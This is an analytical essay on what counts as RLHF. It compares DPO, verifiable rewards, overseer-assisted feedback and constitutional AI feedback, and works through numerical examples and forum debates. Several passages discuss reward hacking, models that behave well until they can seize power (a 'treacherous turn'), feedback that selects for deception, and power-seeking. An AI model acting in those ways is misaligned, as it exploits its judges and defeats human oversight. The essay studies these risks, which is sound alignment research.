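$$0.1\,\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log 1.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

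The minority's answer all but disappears, although there is no longer a reward model or any reinforcement learning to blame.

Other preference-based methods depart further from RLHF. Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives that take the probability of preferring the policy's answer to the reference policy's answer, apply an increasing function to it, and maximise the average. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. If the function is the probability itself, the policy in the example favours A by a factor of only 2.7, and B keeps about 27% of the answers. Ordinary RLHF would produce almost the same split with $\beta$ at about 0.4, so a developer could get it without abandoning scalar rewards or leaving RLHF.

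As Casper and colleagues word them, three of the ten limitations refer to something that DPO has removed or hidden. One is that a reward model can generalise badly from correct labels. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two rated answers 10% of the time and unrated answers the other 80%. With $\beta=1$, a policy that gives the two rated answers 17.6% and 2.4% of the time has a DPO loss of 0.13 on this pair. A policy that gives them 1% and 0.135% of the time also has a loss of 0.13, but it gives unrated answers almost 99% of the time. The comparison does not determine which of these policies training will produce. In DPO the policy has to extrapolate to the unrated answers, as the reward model does in RLHF.

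Another of the three is that optimal reinforcement-learning agents tend to seek power. DPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, but under the ideal conditions it arrives at the same policy. If that policy seeks power, it does so whichever method produced it.

DPO has a better chance of reducing reward hacking than any of the other limitations. In RLHF the policy keeps generating new answers, and the algorithm rewards any that the reward model overrates. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't search for overrated ones. However, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that DPO can still exploit response length. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* cites several DPO variants designed to resist reward hacking, which would be unnecessary if standard DPO already resisted it.

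Standard DPO may worsen the tenth limitation, that a policy can fail in deployment even if its training rewards were correct. DPO needs a labelled pair of answers for every prompt, so the policy cannot train on unlabelled prompts the way InstructGPT did.

DPO completely avoids the instability of reinforcement learning and the two difficulties that come from training a reward model and a policy together. Casper and colleagues classed all of these problems as tractable. DPO doesn't seem to overcome any of the ten fundamental limitations, so counting it as RLHF would probably not shorten the list.

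### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a much clearer case because it lacks two of the three processes. A program runs the model's code against unit tests, or compares its answer with the correct one, and usually returns 1 or 0. Nobody judges the individual outputs, and no reward model is trained.

With verifiable rewards, people still choose the problems and write the tests, but they do this before the model has produced anything. Kaufmann and colleagues say that RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because a person defines and refines the objective during training, rather than specifying it beforehand. By that standard, training with verifiable rewards is ordinary reinforcement learning.

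They have become standard for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Lambert's team coined the name in autumn 2024 for its work on Tülu 3, an open model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in 2025. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to post-training large reasoning models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reinforcement learning is central to systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 partly because rewards that a program can check are available. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert names verifiable rewards and related reasoning training as the main areas of innovation in post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, this kind of reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying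 model. Lambert reports that the share has been growing since for frontier models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method an improvement over RLHF because it needs no human feedback. That is fair for arithmetic and unit tests, but Liu and colleagues note that such rewards do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone, and regard the two methods as complementary. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* still describes RLHF as dominant for alignment. Many models are trained with both methods, so "RLHF" describes a stage of training more accurately than it describes a finished model.

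Verifiable rewards escape some of the fundamental limitations where a reliable checker exists. An answer key can grade a calculation that no rater could follow, and a confident tone won't change the grade. The developer also doesn't have to pay for a judgment of each output. But verifiable rewards don't help with the two forty-page proofs from the first section, because no checker can read them.

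Reward hacking and power-seeking remain possible because neither depends on human feedback. For instance, if a sorting program is tested on only five lists, a policy can earn full reward by memorising the five sorted lists.

The method also has a difficulty of its own, which is that successes can be too rare to learn from. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score better than the others. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the algorithm samples 16, the chance of seeing even one success is

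$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

The rest of the time, all 16 attempts score 0, so there is nothing to reinforce. Human raters could at least have said which attempt came closest to succeeding.

### Changing the wrong component

The main objection to the narrow definition is that a developer can stop using RLHF by changing a component that did not cause the problem. Casper and colleagues' advice to avoid fundamental problems "by not using RLHF" makes this easy to overlook. A company whose raters cannot judge difficult code could switch to DPO and truthfully say that it no longer uses RLHF, even though its raters would be no better at judging code.

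Reward hacking can also persist without reinforcement learning if the developer still uses a flawed reward model to select answers. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model generates $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose that one answer in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score. With one answer per prompt, users see such an answer 1% of the time. With $N=100$, they see one 63% of the time, because $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$.

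A defender of the narrow definition can reply that it at least shows what has changed:

| Method | Do people judge outputs? | Is there a learned reward model? | Does reinforcement learning train the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, narrowly defined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Only implicitly, within the policy | No |
| Best-of-$N$ sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifiable rewards | No | No | Yes |

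A company that moves from RLHF to DPO still uses the same human labels, so concerns about its raters still apply. If it moves to verifiable rewards, the checker should be examined instead. If all four methods were called RLHF, the name would not show that the company had changed its method in either case.

This is a good reply, but it supports listing the components more than it supports using the name. A company could truthfully say it "does not use RLHF" if it used DPO, best-of-$N$ sampling or verifiable rewards, but only verifiable rewards take the raters' judgment out of the process.

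## Two wider definitions: training on an overseer's judgment, and a family that includes AI feedback

Under two wider definitions, the essential part of RLHF is judging outputs, so a method can qualify without a separate reward model. Only one of the definitions requires the judge to be a person.

### An overseer who may have help

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF. He says the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions, "maybe with the assistance of AI systems", by how much they expect to like the consequences. Developers then train the model to produce actions that get high evaluations. This is the core of the overseer definition, which requires a human judge but leaves open the form of the feedback, the training algorithm and how much help the judge gets.

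Christiano expects simple versions of this strategy to run into two difficulties that may make them unworkable. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a model may take a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it can get away with behaving badly. The damage from such a turn might come too fast for anyone to correct, and developers would struggle to estimate the risk during training. Even if the simple versions are unworkable, he says, many of the remedies "still have the same basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations of actions".

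An overseer's judgment is "expensive" compared with a unit test, which a developer can run on every output at almost no cost. One judgment may take ten minutes or a week, so training has to make do with a limited number of them. This limit applies whether the overseer works alone, has an AI critic or listens to two AI systems debate. Christiano gives this as a reason for starting with plain RLHF. Before 2017, he recalls, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He considered using feedback generated by an algorithm for the first demonstration, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

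In the same post, Christiano writes of "fundamental difficulties with RLHF" and the feasibility of "fundamental improvements to RLHF". These phrases are hard to reconcile under the 2023 survey's criterion, because anything that overcomes a fundamental difficulty can't be an improved form of RLHF.

The phrases are consistent if "RLHF" means something narrower in the first than in the second. Let $S$ be the class of procedures in which people judge outputs unaided, and let $O$ be the class of all procedures that train on a human overseer's judgments, with or without help. Since $O$ contains $S$, both of these can be true of a limitation $\ell$:

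$$\ell \in F(S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell \notin F(O)$$

That is, every unaided procedure has the limitation, but at least one assisted procedure does not. Christiano thinks something like the first part may well be true of the difficulty of evaluating consequences, but he treats the second as an open question. He considers debate and recursive reward modelling plausible approaches for "mildly superhuman systems" and expects harder problems to remain after that.

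The two remedies he names for the fundamental difficulties work in different ways. Iterated amplification improves the judging. An overseer breaks a hard question into parts, gives them to AI assistants and combines the answers, and developers use the results to train a more capable assistant. Adversarial training changes what the overseer judges, because developers look for inputs on which the model misbehaves and train on those. Suppose a model would do something disastrous on one prompt in 100,000. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, and the chance that this many ordinary prompts would include even one of the disastrous kind is

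$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{31{,}000}\approx 27\%$$

If developers can find such prompts and make them a hundred times more common, the training set will contain about 31 of them. This may not prevent a treacherous turn, since a model waiting for a real opportunity might recognise a staged one. But a person still judges the outputs, so this kind of adversarial training fits the overseer definition.

Christiano uses "RLHF" in more than one sense. When he says his team could not yet build "anything more fancy than RLHF", he is treating amplification as something other than RLHF. But the ways of improving RLHF that he calls "straightforward" include feedback that combines human and AI work. The distinction was also unclear in practice. Raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison and used citations that the model had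 provided. Those citations could count as part of the output or as an AI's help in judging it.

### The exchange of December 2022

A month before Christiano's post, Buck Shlegeris (2022) tried to separate several questions he thought people were mixing up, in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*.

One question was whether it is promising to build a powerful AI system using RLHF with feedback from unaided humans. Shlegeris thought this would probably go badly. The overseer sometimes does not know whether an action is good, so the feedback can't select for good actions. When the overseer is wrong, the feedback selects for deception. Even with perfect feedback, a model might behave well only until it had a chance to seize power. He added that few alignment researchers seriously propose this plan.

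Another question was about "RLHF broadly construed", by which he meant pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it on some overseer's evaluations of its actions. He thought that good alignment plans would very likely include this, and that the best current plans gave human overseers help from AI and software and had a red team choose some of the inputs. But he was reluctant to call RLHF an alignment plan in itself. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network, will probably be part of any plan too, and he wouldn't call that an alignment technique.

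In an aside, Shlegeris wondered whether it was unreasonable to use "RLHF" for reinforcement learning on any kind of overseer feedback. He said that he didn't really care about the terminology, but that people seemed to use the term this way in practice, whether or not the overseer was an unaided human. This is about as clear a statement of the overseer definition as anyone gives.

The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied that these two questions were relatively uncontroversial, since "RLHF, narrowly construed" was of course not sufficient for alignment and "RLHF, very broadly construed" was of course useful. At least one later post turned these phrases into the labels "Vanilla-RLHF-Plan" and "Broadly-Construed-RLHF". Davidad thought the controversial question was whether to do research on schemes that use RLHF as a building block. Shlegeris had called such research promising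 without arguing for it directly, and davidad feared that careful reasoning about the easy questions would make his claim that it was promising more persuasive than it should be. Shlegeris replied that he had not intended this and that people really do conflate the questions.

davidad also objected to how broad a class of methods Shlegeris was discussing. Shlegeris shared the worry that training on an overseer's evaluations selects for models that merely look aligned, but he knew of no compelling alternative, because training on a reward signal "is basically all of machine learning". davidad pointed out that the underlying concern was about human feedback, but Shlegeris had phrased the question in terms of overseer feedback and then answered it for any reward signal. Even if there is no alternative to reward signals, there may be alternatives to human judgment, such as verifiable rewards.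 Shlegeris agreed that he had conflated overseer feedback with reward signals in general, but he didn't think it affected the situation much.

Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that davidad had proposed an alternative to training on human feedback. If the solution was to use AI-assisted humans as overseers, Kirk wrote, that "doesn't seem to be a real difference" from what Shlegeris was describing. His objection is about how to classify the method, which would still train on an overseer's judgments even if AI assistance made the labels far more accurate.

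davidad then suggested a method that is outside the class. Developers would train a policy to achieve formally specified goals within a simulation of the real world. People would look at the results and specify better goals if they didn't like what they saw. Since training would not reward the policy for winning their approval, it would not push the policy to mislead them.

Kirk doubted that this would work, because either the formal goals would leave out most of what people care about, or someone would have to specify all of it, which is much of the original problem. Kirk also saw a weaker pressure toward outputs that look good, because people would be searching for goals that produced such outputs. Someone who tries 100 goals and keeps the one with the best-looking simulation is selecting for appearance, much as best-of-$N$ sampling selects for a high score. If Kirk is right, the problem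 of misled raters is a passed-on limitation even for a method that doesn't train on approval.

A commenter called JanB separated the problems by their source. Ignorant or mistaken overseers are a problem for RLHF in particular, and assisted oversight is an attempt to solve it. A model that behaves well while waiting for a chance to misbehave is a problem for any reinforcement learning based only on outputs, so JanB expected recursive reward modelling to have it too. On this view, helping the overseer might remove the first problem from the list of fundamental limitations, but not the second.

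### Names for the improved version

Ajeya Cotra, whose comment on the motives for early RLHF research Shlegeris recommends, also distinguished plain RLHF from something better at about the same time. She thought that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining "un-enhanced RLHF", and she mentioned OpenAI's work on AI-written critiques as a step in another direction. The adjective suggests that enhanced RLHF would still be RLHF. However, one of her reasons for working on plain human feedback was that it provides a baseline for judging whether other alignment schemes work better, and a separate name for the plain version helps with that comparison.

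*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "RLHF++" separately from RLHF and treats it as another name for scalable oversight, the project of supervising systems that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The post describes something in this category as the AI labs' best guess at how to align more capable models. One example is OpenAI, where Jan Leike took over Christiano's team in 2021. According to Shlegeris, the company's alignment plan emphasised using models to assist human evaluation. Scaling RLHF in this sense meant strengthening human overseers while keeping them involved in training the model.

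| Writer or post | Plain version | Wider or improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Simple versions | Improvements to RLHF |
| Shlegeris | RLHF with unaided humans | RLHF broadly construed |
| davidad | RLHF, narrowly construed | RLHF, very broadly construed |
| Cotra | Un-enhanced RLHF | Other strategies that build on human feedback |
| *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* | RLHF | RLHF++, or scalable oversight |

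Most of these writers kept "RLHF" in their names for the wider version. They belonged to one small community and read one another's posts, so their usage is weak evidence of how the field as a whole used the term.

The better argument for the overseer definition is that it avoids the main weakness of the narrow one, under which a company stops doing RLHF when it switches to DPO, even if the same raters still supply the judgments. Under the overseer definition, the company would have to stop training on people's judgments altogether, and then the question of whether those people can judge difficult outputs would no longer arise in the same form.

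### A family that includes AI judges

The family definition drops the requirement that the judge be a person. Ji and colleagues' survey *AI Alignment* calls the family RLxF and describes AI feedback as an extension of RLHF. An unspecified judge replaces the human rater $\mathcal{H}$ in the feedback function from the first section, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. An engineer given a file of comparisons could fit the reward model and train the policy without knowing whether people or models had made the choices.

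Mixed data are also a reason to prefer the family definition. Suppose a developer fits one reward model to 100,000 comparisons, 30,000 made by people and 70,000 by an AI model. No particular percentage marks where training on human feedback becomes training on AI feedback. Someone who uses the overseer definition could say that only part of the training was RLHF, but the reward model has a single set of parameters, and nobody can easily divide its scores into a human part and an AI part.

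The disadvantage is that the name RLxF doesn't identify the judge, which may be what a user or regulator most wants to know. The term covers both a panel of doctors evaluating medical advice and a small language model evaluating the same advice.

People have used the same grouping to support opposite conclusions. Ji and colleagues use it as a framework for scalable oversight. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues use the label RLxF to criticise human and AI feedback together. They argue that these methods fail to capture the complexity of human ethics, and that the usual goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless conflict with one another. That conflict does not depend on who supplies the feedback. If a truthful answer about poisons would help most people who ask but enable a few to do harm, an AI judge has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness just as a human does.

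An optimist about RLxF needs only one kind of judge that works, but a critic needs a reason that applies to every kind. The conflict between goals is such a reason, while fatigue applies only to human raters. Optimists can also claim too much. If an AI judge can check long programs reliably, then RLxF can train a model to write them, but it doesn't follow that human feedback can.

### A dispute over what "RLHF" referred to

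A more recent argument shows how much can depend on the definition. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone. The blogger was much less pessimistic. He estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misalignment by multiplying five numbers:

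$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%$$

The first is the probability that someone builds superintelligent agents, the second that "RLHF" does not make them safe by default, and the third that more sophisticated alignment methods also fail. The fourth is the probability that humanity doesn't shut the systems down after a near miss, and the fifth that they can defeat humanity.

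In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms gave several reasons to doubt the second number. He put the chance that developers will make meaningful use of RLHF in building superintelligence at below 70%, because high-quality human feedback is expensive and new paradigms may replace it. He wrote that most computing power already goes to pretraining, AI feedback and verifiable rewards. He also argued that RLHF teaches a model to satisfy its raters, which is different from being good: "If slaveholders used RLHF, the AI would learn to argue for slavery." He described the problem as a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns the noise and biases in the training data along with the intended behaviour.

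A commenter called 1a3orn objected that Bentham's Bulldog had meant something wider by "RLHF". The blogger had defined misalignment by default as what would happen if developers built superintelligence "with roughly the methods we're currently using (RLHF)". 1a3orn read "RLHF" here as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and called this usage imprecise but "not far from common usage". Bentham's Bulldog confirmed this reading when Harms asked, and Harms added a correction to the post. In the comments, Harms conceded that the argument now seemed too narrowly focused on RLHF.

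The correction removes most of the first argument. If "RLHF" includes AI feedback, a shift from human to AI feedback does not make RLHF obsolete. RLHF could still become obsolete if entirely new methods replaced all the current ones.

The definition of RLHF also affects what one of Harms's examples shows. He had pointed out that Claude, which he considered probably the most visibly well-behaved language model, was aligned with much less RLHF than many earlier models. Its developer, Anthropic, relied more on AI feedback guided by a written constitution. Claude's good behaviour is some evidence that RLHF is weaker than the alternative if the term means human feedback, but it is evidence in RLHF's favour if the term means current alignment methods in general. Harms replied in the comments that even if Claude were perfectly aligned, anyone who thinks current methods are sufficient would still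 have to explain the more obvious failures of other companies' models.

The overfitting argument still applies to AI feedback, which is also finite and biased. The argument about slaveholders applies with some adjustment, since an AI judge would presumably favour slavery if slaveholders had written its constitution. But the argument that human approval rewards flattery does not automatically apply to an AI judge, which may not reward flattery.

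1a3orn also criticized the standard for success that Harms applied to AI feedback. Harms had faulted RLHF because models trained with it sometimes violated ordinary norms, for instance through sycophancy or hostility, but he had faulted AI feedback because a constitution would have to settle hard problems in moral philosophy, such as population ethics. 1a3orn thought the second standard far too demanding, since a system can behave well in its role without having solved ethics. In terms of the threshold $\tau$ from the second section, Harms had allowed RLHF some imperfection and AI feedback hardly any. Harms agreed that an AI system need not be perfect, but thought the standard should be higher than for humans, who have fewer opportunities to transform the world.

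The wider definition of RLHF does not by itself change the 2.6%. Multiplying the second and third numbers gives the share of cases in which all alignment methods fail, which is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, or 9%. If "RLHF" covers only human feedback, AI feedback moves to the third stage. Human feedback alone might fail in 60% of cases, but if the later methods fail in 15% of those cases, the product is still 9%. Under the narrow reading, showing that human feedback is inadequate therefore raises the second number, but it raises the final estimate only if the other methods can't make up for it.

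The exchange is less informative about how AI companies describe their training, because it consists of opinions from a forum. 1a3orn doubted that anyone at a leading lab still used RLHF "in the old dumb sense", and said Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment (in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules) had made it obsolete. Another commenter denied that Bentham's Bulldog had consistently used the word in the wide sense, and thought it reasonable for Harms to address RLHF itself. Harms qualified his own claim about Claude with "at least back when these details were public", so outsiders may be unable to tell how much of each kind of feedback a company uses, whatever it calls its method.

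### Whether a wide class leaves anything fundamental

The obvious objection to both wider definitions is that they admit so many remedies that hardly any limitation could be fundamental. The overseer definition sets no limit on how much help the overseer can have. davidad distinguished three reward functions relevant to RLHF: the learned one, the clicks of a human rater, and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. If that research group counts as an overseer, the definition includes a procedure with almost no errors of judgment, so poor judgment is not a fundamental limitation of RLHF under this definition.

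But nobody could carry out that procedure. If the group needed 200 working hours to evaluate one proof, 1,000 labels would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one person. It makes more sense to consider only the procedures in $O$ that developers could afford. A larger budget widens that class, so it can shorten the list of fundamental limitations but can't lengthen it. With a stated budget, calling a limitation fundamental is a substantive claim again. For example, the claim could be that no procedure costing less than $10 million can produce reliable labels for forty-page proofs, and a single cheaper success would refute it. The list could also change over time, because AI assistance that is too expensive now may become affordable.

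An overseer could also come to rely on help so heavily that they contribute nothing. If an overseer approves whatever an AI critic recommends, the method is effectively AI feedback, and the overseer definition becomes the family definition. One could prevent this by requiring that the overseer's own judgment be able to change the label. A developer could test whether it does by inserting 100 critic reports with known errors and counting how many the overseer rejects.

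Defenders of a wide class have another reply to the objection, which is that the members of the class fail for the same reasons. RLHF and debate, for example, both reward a model for convincing a judge. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is its true value $u$ plus an error $e$. The optimal policy from the first section then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{e(x,y)/\beta}$$

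(In the last factor, the first $e$ is the mathematical constant and the second is the judge's error.) The formula is the same whether the judge is an unaided person, an assisted person or an AI model, so in each case the policy will favour answers that the judge overrates.

So if overcoming a problem means eliminating it completely, exploitation of the judge's errors is fundamental to the whole family, as long as every judge makes some errors. How much harm they do depends on their size and on how strongly the policy is optimised. In the first section's example, scoring the wrong answer two points higher made the optimal policy favour it by a factor of about seven when $\beta=1$. If an assisted judge scores it only 0.2 points higher, the factor falls to about 1.2, but reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 brings it back to about seven. When the judge's errors are a tenth as large, the same damage therefore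 takes about ten times as much optimisation.

The damage may also depend on how developers use the judgments. In the 2022 exchange, davidad argued that reinforcement learning worsens human errors more than filtering does. A language model learns from ordinary text that well-reasoned answers tend to be true. Filtering its outputs preserves this association, but reinforcement learning can break it.

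Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, constructed a toy example to illustrate the point. A model's output is a weighted mixture of three parts: content that is both true and persuasive, content that is true but adds nothing to persuasiveness, and content that is persuasive but adds nothing to truth. The judge can measure only persuasiveness. The weights start out equal. The first two parts have an average strength of 1, the third averages 2, and all three have a standard deviation of 1, so the average output initially scores 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth.

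Reinforcement learning that adjusts only the weights will give all the weight to the third part, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. Filtering by the same judge, with the same blind spot, can also reach a persuasiveness of 2, although only about one output in 60 is that persuasive. Those outputs have an average truth score of about 1.17, so truth rises instead of falling.

Christiano replied in the comments on Shlegeris's post that the result depends on a restriction built into the example, in which the model cannot change its weights to increase truth and persuasiveness together. He argued that, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, this kind of mismatch arises only if the model's capabilities are limited in some such way. Shlegeris cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues that compared best-of-$N$ sampling with reinforcement learning and found a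 similar relationship between the score used in training and a more trusted score under both. Marks himself doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people observe in RLHF.

The shared cause therefore supports the modest claim that no method in the family is immune to exploitation of its judge. To show that a limitation is fundamental in a sense that matters to a developer, a critic would have to show that the damage stays unacceptably large for every feasible judge and every feasible way of using the judgments, which nobody in the 2022 exchange tried to do.

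## AI feedback: whether the human limit is removed or moved

If people judge difficult tasks badly because human intelligence is limited, an obvious remedy is to have a machine judge them instead. The best-known early attempt, *Constitutional AI* (2022), addressed harm rather than difficulty. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harmful answers by having a language model, rather than people, judge which answers were harmful. The model was guided by a short list of written principles that they called a constitution.

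### How a constitution becomes a training signal

The process starts with a chatbot that helps even when it shouldn't. It had learned through ordinary RLHF from people's comparisons of which answers were more helpful, but nobody had rated its answers for harm. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest after seeing examples.

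In one example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The developers then tell it to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. They tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking. They run four such rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing a principle at random from a list of 16 each time. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

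The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For the larger models, skipping the critique made almost no difference.

The labels for reinforcement learning come from the next stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and a principle from a second list of 16. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The developers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B", and rescale them to add up to 1. If $p$ is the resulting probability for A, the reward model's loss on this pair is

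$$L=-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is lowest when

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A human rater who picks A supplies $p=1$, while a feedback model that prefers A with 75% confidence supplies $p=0.75$, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the scores. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF.

### The labels that people still supplied

The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but that is true only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both goals, and that they used only AI labels for harmlessness to demonstrate the technique.

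People also wrote the principles and worked examples given to the feedback model before each comparison. In one variant, the feedback model was the helpful chatbot itself, which reasoned step by step before choosing. Human labels had therefore shaped the feedback model as well as the reward model. Under the narrow and overseer definitions, this training is RLHF for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

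Anthropic still uses a constitution in training. The January 2026 version, published in *Claude's new constitution*, replaces the list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude models should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The same worry applies to AI feedback, since a model with flawed values would also be a flawed judge.

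### Two meanings of dependence

Casper and colleagues argue that AI feedback "still fundamentally depends on humans" because people produced the judge model's training data, write its prompts, and decide how to use its answers.

The strongest reason to take this dependence seriously is that an AI judge can learn people's misconceptions along with their knowledge, and nobody can easily check its verdicts beyond the limits of human judgment. To test whether language models could identify the better of two answers, Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs that researchers had written and ranked themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger models came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is good evidence about questions for which the researchers knew the right answer, but nobody has a known right answer for the two forty-page proofs in the first section.

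The opposing argument is that a judge can depend on people without sharing their limits. A calculator depends on its designers but doesn't make their arithmetic mistakes. The survey calls the problem fundamental because the judge's capacity is limited, but a model trained on human text may have read the work of more specialists than any rater could. It can also check page 31 as carefully as page 1. People arguably ought to control the prompts, since the developer wants the judge to apply human standards.

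The second argument seems right about what is possible. A judge's human origins make the limitation permanent only if the judge inherits the weakness that caused it, and that can vary between judges.

### One example with two AI judges

In the survey's example from the second section, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 10, but human raters overlook B's value 60% of the time and score it 0. Suppose a developer can replace the raters with either of two AI judges. One has learned to imitate the raters, and the other overlooks B's value only 10% of the time.

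| Judge | Overlooks B's value | Prefers B | Average score for B | $r_B-r_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% | 40% | 4 | −0.41 |
| AI that imitates them | 60% | 40% | 4 | −0.41 |
| More attentive AI | 10% | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

If the policy starts out equally likely to choose either option and $\beta=1$, it chooses B 40% of the time after training on the imitator's labels and 90% of the time after training on the attentive judge's labels. Both are forms of AI feedback, but only the attentive judge reduces the limitation that the imitator passes on.

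If a judge overlooks B's value with probability $q$, the comparisons favour B only when $q$ is below 0.5. The average scores favour B when $10(1-q)>1$, or $q$ is below 0.9. Scoring takes people more effort than comparing, but a model can do either easily.

Imitation can also make an error worse. If the imitator has learned that raters prefer A 60% of the time, but the developer records only its more likely choice, every label favours A. Bai and colleagues found that the feedback model's probabilities worked much better as labels than 0s and 1s, and suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

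That remedy was unavailable when the feedback model reasoned step by step, because it usually committed to one option and gave it a probability near 1. The probabilities were therefore limited to between 40% and 60%. In the example, if each judge commits to an option every time, this limit gives B an average label of 0.58 from the attentive judge and 0.48 from the imitator. The score gaps shrink to 0.32 and −0.08 but keep their signs, so the limit weakens good and bad labels alike, much as a larger $\beta$ would.

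Mixing human and AI labels can help or hurt. If 30% of the labels come from the human raters and 70% from the attentive judge, B wins 75% of the comparisons:

$$0.3\times 0.4 + 0.7\times 0.9 = 0.75$$

Most labels favour B whenever the attentive judge supplies more than a fifth of them. But developers often use scarce human labels to correct plentiful AI ones. If the developer adjusted the attentive judge until it matched the raters, the share of comparisons favouring B would fall from 90% to 40%. Human labels are worth paying for as a correction only when they are more accurate than the AI labels.

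### Why a disagreement rate is hard to interpret

Casper and colleagues report that people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 46% and 22% of the time in three experiments, the last by Lee and colleagues in 2023. These rates are hard to interpret. In the studies their survey reviewed, human raters disagreed with one another or with the researchers 23% to 37% of the time. The tasks were different, but by this rough comparison, a 22% disagreement rate is no worse than the rate among people.

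A disagreement rate also doesn't identify who is wrong. If a person is right with probability $h$, an AI judge is right with probability $a$, and they err independently on a choice between two answers, they disagree with probability

$$d=h(1-a)+a(1-h)$$

Low disagreement between an AI judge and people is reassuring only if the people are good at the task. A person who is right 80% of the time and an AI judge that is right 97% of the time disagree about 22% of the time, and the rate is the same if their accuracies are swapped. In the example of A and B, the attentive judge would disagree with the raters 58% of the time, while a judge that copied all their mistakes would never disagree with them.

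Comparing the finished chatbots avoids this problem, provided that people can judge the results. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare 24 versions of their models, with 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The crowdworkers judged the chatbot trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels.

However, the human labels dated from a period when raters simply looked for the more harmless answer, which favoured refusals such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who later tested the finished chatbots had new instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one, if both were equally harmless. This put the human-trained chatbot at a disadvantage unrelated to whether its judges were human. Human raters with the new instructions might have done as well as the AI judge. The experiment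 did show that AI feedback lets developers change the goal by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

The AI labels also led to reward hacking. With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances to most of its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and then told the user that they were "valued and worthy". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, but a person first had to notice the problem.

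### Judging research proposals

Most people can recognise a harmful answer about wifi, but judging whether a research project will work is much harder, and AI judges have had trouble with this too.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can distinguish sound research proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, correctly classified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the proposals were sound, so roughly 70% of the model's verdicts were wrong.

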